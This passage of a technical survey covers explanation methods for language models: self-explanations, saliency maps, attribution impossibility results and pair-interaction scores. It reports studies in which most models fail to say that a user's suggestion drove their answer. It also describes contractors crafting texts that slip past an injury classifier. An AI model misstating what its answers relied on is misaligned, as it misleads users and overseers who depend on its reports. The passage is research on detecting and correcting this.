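A contradiction between two sentences is easier to describe in writing than to show by colouring words. But the written explanations came from people's own reasons for suspecting a review, not from a trained classifier's attribution scores. The ratings therefore measure plausibility. The words people would choose are a poor guide to whether a map is faithful, and the reasons they would give may also be a poor guide to the model's reasons.

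### Asking a language model what it relied on

The simplest approach is to ask a language model to explain its own answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations help people predict the model's behavior. Twenty-eight participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a changed version, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

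Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. In other cases, a persuasive detail sometimes led people to abandon a correct prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses another language model instead of human readers and reaches a more favourable conclusion. The explanations helped that model predict the answers of every model in the study, so they may contain useful information that people find hard to apply.

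In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked a narrower question, which they could check by experiment. They asked whether a model given a suggested answer in its prompt, from a user, a retrieved passage or another outside source, correctly reports whether its own answer depended on that suggestion.

To find out, they removed the source and asked the question four more times. A source is influential if the model gave the source's answer when it was present, but at most once in the four attempts without it. It is non-influential if the model did not give the source's answer in the first place, or gave it at least three times without the source. Cases with two matches out of four do not count. The study then defines two kinds of error:

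- An omission occurs when the source was influential but the model does not credit it.
- A false attribution occurs when the source was non-influential but the model credits it.

Suppose a user suggests that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model agrees. If it answers "Canberra" all four times when asked without the suggestion, failing to mention the user's suggestion is an omission. If the user instead suggests Canberra and the model would have said so anyway, crediting the user is a false attribution.

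Zhou and colleagues first tested eleven leading models, which they asked to end each answer with a line stating what the answer relied on. Nine of the models failed to credit influential suggestions in 69–99% of cases. GPT-5 mini omitted only 29% of influential suggestions, but it also credited 65% of non-influential ones. GPT-5.5 omitted 45% of influential suggestions and credited 23% of non-influential ones.

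The team then trained four smaller models with a method called CREDIT. It takes a model's own responses, uses the removal test to determine the correct final line, replaces only that line and trains the model on the result. No person has to label anything. These are the error rates for user suggestions on test questions that the training did not include:

| Model | Omission, before | Omission, after | False attribution, before | False attribution, after |
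|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 14% | 1% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 6% | 21% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 66% | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 56% | 19% | 19% | 12% |

Omissions fell in all four models, but false attributions rose in two. Qwen3-8B's low initial rate of false attributions means little because the model rarely credited anything.

A model could get many cases right by crediting the user whenever its answer matched the suggestion, which would tell the user nothing new. The team therefore also analyzed the matching answers separately. On these, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy (1 minus the average of the two error rates) rose from 0.49 to 0.77 after training, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The trained model had evidently learned to do more than check for agreement.

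When trained to admit in its reasoning that suggestions had influenced it, Qwen3-8B often acknowledged suggestions there but still left all the influential ones out of its final answer.

The improvement carried over only partly to other sources. After training on four kinds of source, Qwen3-8B also improved on two new kinds, but hardly at all on notes in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model). Training on user suggestions alone reduced its balanced accuracy at crediting the results of software tools from 0.72 to 0.53.

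Like leave-one-out scores, the definition of influence misses redundant sources. If a user and a retrieved passage both suggest Sydney, and either alone is enough to change the answer, the correct final line would credit neither. This case did not arise in the study, because its prompts contained either one source or several that contradicted each other.

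## Whether scores for single words can explain a prediction

Most research on saliency maps tries to improve the scores. Another view is that the format is at fault, whichever method produces the scores, because an explanation should show how the model would behave if the input changed, and one score per word does not contain enough information to do that. Even Bastings and Filippova, who recommend saliency methods over attention, concede that a separate weight for each token is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

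### What a highlighted word leads people to expect

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) adopt the premise about changed inputs in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*. In one example, a system correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the word "documentary" in the descriptions of both films, so a reader would assume the system had compared the descriptions. But when the team replaced either or both words with "romance", the system still answered "yes".

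The team then made similar replacements for 50 yes-or-no questions and tried to predict from the original map whether the answer would ever change. They added up the scores of the words they were going to replace and predicted a change if the total was above a threshold. The best single-word methods were right for 72% of the questions, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 52%. The 72% is somewhat inflated because the team chose the threshold that worked best for each method. Single-word scores therefore give some information about how the answer responds to changed inputs, but predictions based on them are often wrong.

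### Two models with the same map

A two-word example proves that the scores can leave the model's behaviour open. Let *n* be 1 if a text contains "not" and 0 if it doesn't, and let *g* do the same for "good". Two invented models score how positive the text is:

model A = *g* − 2*ng*

model B = −*n*

Model A treats "good" as praise and "not" as a word that reverses it. Model B ignores "good" and treats "not" as a complaint.

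| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | 0 | −1 |
| "good" | 1 | 0 |
| "not good" | −1 | −1 |

Both models give "not good" a score of −1. A word's Shapley value is the average change in score when it is added, taken over every order of adding the words. In model A, if "not" comes first, it changes the score by 0 and "good" then changes it by −1. If "good" comes first, it changes the score by +1 and "not" then changes it by −2. The averages are −1 for "not" and 0 for "good". In model B, "not" always contributes −1 and "good" always contributes 0, so its Shapley values are the same as model A's.

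Integrated gradients also gives "not" a score of −1 and "good" a score of 0 in both models. On the path from an empty text to "not good", *n* and *g* rise together from 0 to 1. In model A, the gradient for "not" is −2*g*, which averages −1, and the gradient for "good" is 1 − 2*n*, which averages 0. In model B, the gradients are −1 and 0 all along the path.

A developer looking at either map would see "not" strongly coloured and "good" uncoloured. Neither map would show that model A gives "good" by itself a score of 1 while model B gives it 0. Calculating the word scores more accurately would not help, because both sets are already exact.

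Leave-one-out scores do distinguish the models here:

| Method | "not" in A | "good" in A | "not" in B | "good" in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Different models can have identical leave-one-out scores. Suppose one model outputs 1 if a review contains "awful" or "terrible", and another outputs 1 for every text. In a review with both words, each word scores 0 in both models, because deleting any one word leaves the output at 1. The models' outputs differ only when both words are deleted.

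Scores for single words leave out more information as a text gets longer, because a model could respond differently to every subset of the words. Twenty scores can determine the model's responses to all the subsets of a 20-word text only if we already know that the model follows a simple rule, such as adding up a fixed contribution from each word.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result. They consider a user who sees the scores for one input and wants to know how the model responds to small changes in one feature, for example whether increasing it raises or lowers the output. The theorem has four conditions:

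- The attribution method is complete: its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output for the baseline.
- The method is linear. If a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- The feature varies continuously, and the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about.
- The model could be any member of a rich class of functions, including functions made of a few straight-line pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

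SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Under these conditions, any rule for drawing conclusions from the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

In the example, specificity is the probability that the user correctly answers "raises", and sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly answers "lowers", each for the least favourable model. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, so the theorem means that using the scores is not guaranteed to be better than guessing.

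A case with one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline is *x* = 0 and the input is *x* = 2. One model outputs *x*/2, and another outputs the smaller of 2*x* and 3 − *x*. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete method must give *x* a score of 1 in both. But increasing *x* slightly from 2 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The proof constructs such pairs for any score and any two kinds of local behaviour.

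The theorem therefore rules out two common inferences unless the user knows more about the model: that a positive score means increasing the feature would raise the output, and that a score of zero means the feature has no effect. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete. In the one-feature case they are 0.5 and −1, which gives the right answer for both models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the changes are small enough.

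A result about the worst-case model might matter little in practice, so the team also ran experiments with ten networks trained on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. None of the experiments used text. The theorem also does not directly cover deleting a word, because a word's presence has only two possible values. The two models of "not good" are better evidence for that case.

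*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for more methods. It calls an explanation informative if the explanation rules out predictions on other inputs that the original prediction left possible. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at one point could change immediately beside it. They become informative if the user knows a limit on how fast the slope can change. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees unless their depth is limited, in which case it becomes informative. Collecting more explanations does not help, as long as their number is finite.

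This is compatible with the good result for gradients, because a gradient is reliable for small enough changes but does not show how small they must be. Günther and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the setup rather than in badly designed algorithms. Their standard is strict, since they ask what a user can exclude with certainty, and the functions that prevent such certainty may be ones that training rarely produces. They prove their results only for tables and leave text to future work.

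### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on many changed inputs. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing a feature within a range of width *δ* ever changes the output by at least *ε*. If the output can change at a rate of at most *L*, then trying *m* random values detects such an effect with a probability of at least

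1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ᵐ.

With *ε* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five values give a probability of 92%. The test never produces false positives, but the number of runs it needs grows exponentially with the number of features. The team calculates that a probability above 90% takes about 20,000 runs for ten features that may change together.

Questions about text are often narrower, such as whether an actor's name changes a classifier's prediction for a review. A developer can test this by substituting another name and running the classifier again, as Eshuijs and colleagues did with their planted names. This takes one extra run per review and measures the effect directly, but the developer must already suspect that the name matters.

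### A place to start looking

An explanation may not need to predict behaviour if a developer only wants to know what to test next. A saliency map can help with that even if many different models could have produced it. For example, models A and B have identical maps that highlight "not". Deleting that word raises model A's score to 1 and model B's to 0, so one more run is enough to tell them apart.

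In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly consider attribution useful for debugging, initial audits and deciding what to examine first, but insufficient for explaining the model's internal computation. Günther and colleagues also accept it as a rough guide for debugging.

A saliency map identifies influential features in one input. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that an engineer could learn as much by running the model on test examples and noting which features accompany which outputs. Neither approach would reveal much about inputs very different from those examined. Casper knew of no study that had compared the two approaches.

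The hotel-review experiment by Arora, Pruthi and colleagues comes close to such a comparison. LIME and integrated gradients maps gave people no lasting advantage over practising with the classifier alone, which supports Casper's view. But someone examining test examples could easily miss a rare cue, such as a name that appears in a handful of reviews. A faithful map of one mislabelled review might reveal it at once.

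Casper allowed one exception, in which token scores had helped people learn something new about a model. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to block story continuations in which a character is injured. They paid contractors to write continuations that described or implied an injury but that the classifier labeled safe. In one of these, a character tells another to look at his hand and adds that it is his only one.

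The contractors' editing tool highlighted the tokens with the largest gradient norms. When a contractor clicked on a token, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the classifier's injury score most. These are the average times needed to find one failure:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on such failures | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
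| After training on such failures | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Ziegler and colleagues tested the whole tool, so the highlighting may account for only part of the saving. The list of replacements came from running the classifier on changed texts, the approach Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The highlights only had to suggest where to click, and a poor suggestion wasted a few seconds of the contractor's time.

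For an auditor, who cannot clear a model on the strength of its map, the demand that an explanation predict behaviour is more reasonable.

### Scores for pairs of words

If single scores leave out how words combine, a natural remedy is to score the combinations too. One simple definition for two words is

pair score = *f*(both) − *f*(first word only) − *f*(second word only) + *f*(neither).

For "not good", model A has a pair score of −1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −2, and model B has −1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 0, so "not" and "good" interact in model A but act separately in model B. The pair score, the score of each word on its own and the output for an empty text together determine each model completely.

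Pair scores can also improve predictions about real systems. Ye and colleagues developed a method that applies integrated gradients to the attention weights between tokens, one layer at a time, to score pairs. They compared it with single-word methods and with Archipelago, an existing method for pairs. Besides replacing words, they added misleading sentences to passages from HotpotQA and SQuAD, two sets of questions about Wikipedia. The figures are how often each method correctly predicted whether the answer would change:

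| Change to the passage | Best single-word method | Ye and colleagues' pair method | Archipelago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared words replaced | 72% | 84% | 56% |
| Misleading sentence added, HotpotQA | 76% | 78% | 62% |
| Misleading sentence added, SQuAD | 67.7% | 70.0% | 58.6% |

The clearest gain, in the first row, is six of 50 questions. Archipelago did worse than LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients in all three tests, so scoring pairs does not guarantee a better explanation.

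Scoring every pair of words quickly becomes a problem as texts get longer. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs, and a film review of 179 tokens has 15,931. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) therefore uses integrated gradients to select a few influential words and scores only the pairs among them. In model A, this shortcut could discard "good", which has an integrated gradients score of 0, and so miss the interaction. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) reduces the work by assuming that words interact mainly with their neighbours. That assumption works for "not good" but may fail when several words separate "not" from the word it negates.

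Even a short list of word pairs can be hard to interpret. *Faith-Shap* (2022) lists the 15 largest scores for a sentence in which a reviewer remembers being "completely blown away" by the film *Satya*. "Blown" and "away" form a strong positive pair, which makes sense, but "time" and "away" form a negative one. The older Shapley-Taylor method produces a different list for the same sentence, in which the pair "the" and "first" and the pair "watching" and "for" both rank high. It is unclear what a developer should do with such entries.

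Methods can also disagree about whether a pair's effect is positive or negative. For "you might not buy the ideas", which BERT labelled negative, *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* (2023) finds a positive interaction between "not" and "buy", while two other methods find a negative one. Scores for pairs are also not always enough to explain a prediction. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) reports a negative interaction within the phrase "a good" and suggests that some odd results may come from effects involving three or more words.

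Other formats are less cluttered. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) gives each token two scores: a positive or negative value, and an importance that sets the value's weight in an average. This format describes transformers better than simple addition does, but it could not describe model A, since no weighted average of 0 for "not" and 1 for "good" equals −1. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated, and it scores groups of features instead.

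Scores for pairs of phrases may be easier to understand than scores for pairs of words. For two sentences that contradict each other, phrase scores might link "is playing" with "taking a nap" instead of linking each word separately. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared single tokens, token pairs and phrase pairs on two models and two tasks. It counted more evenly spread scores as more complex, since a display with a few high scores should be easier to understand. Token pairs were consistently the most complex, while phrase pairs were about as simple as single tokens.

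Phrase pairs were also the most useful for predicting the original model's outputs in 9 of 12 comparisons, improving F1 by up to 7.9 points over no explanation. But another language model made these predictions, so the study does not show that people would benefit. Phrase pairs did worse than single tokens on comprehensiveness, probably because a readable phrase includes words that had little effect on the prediction.
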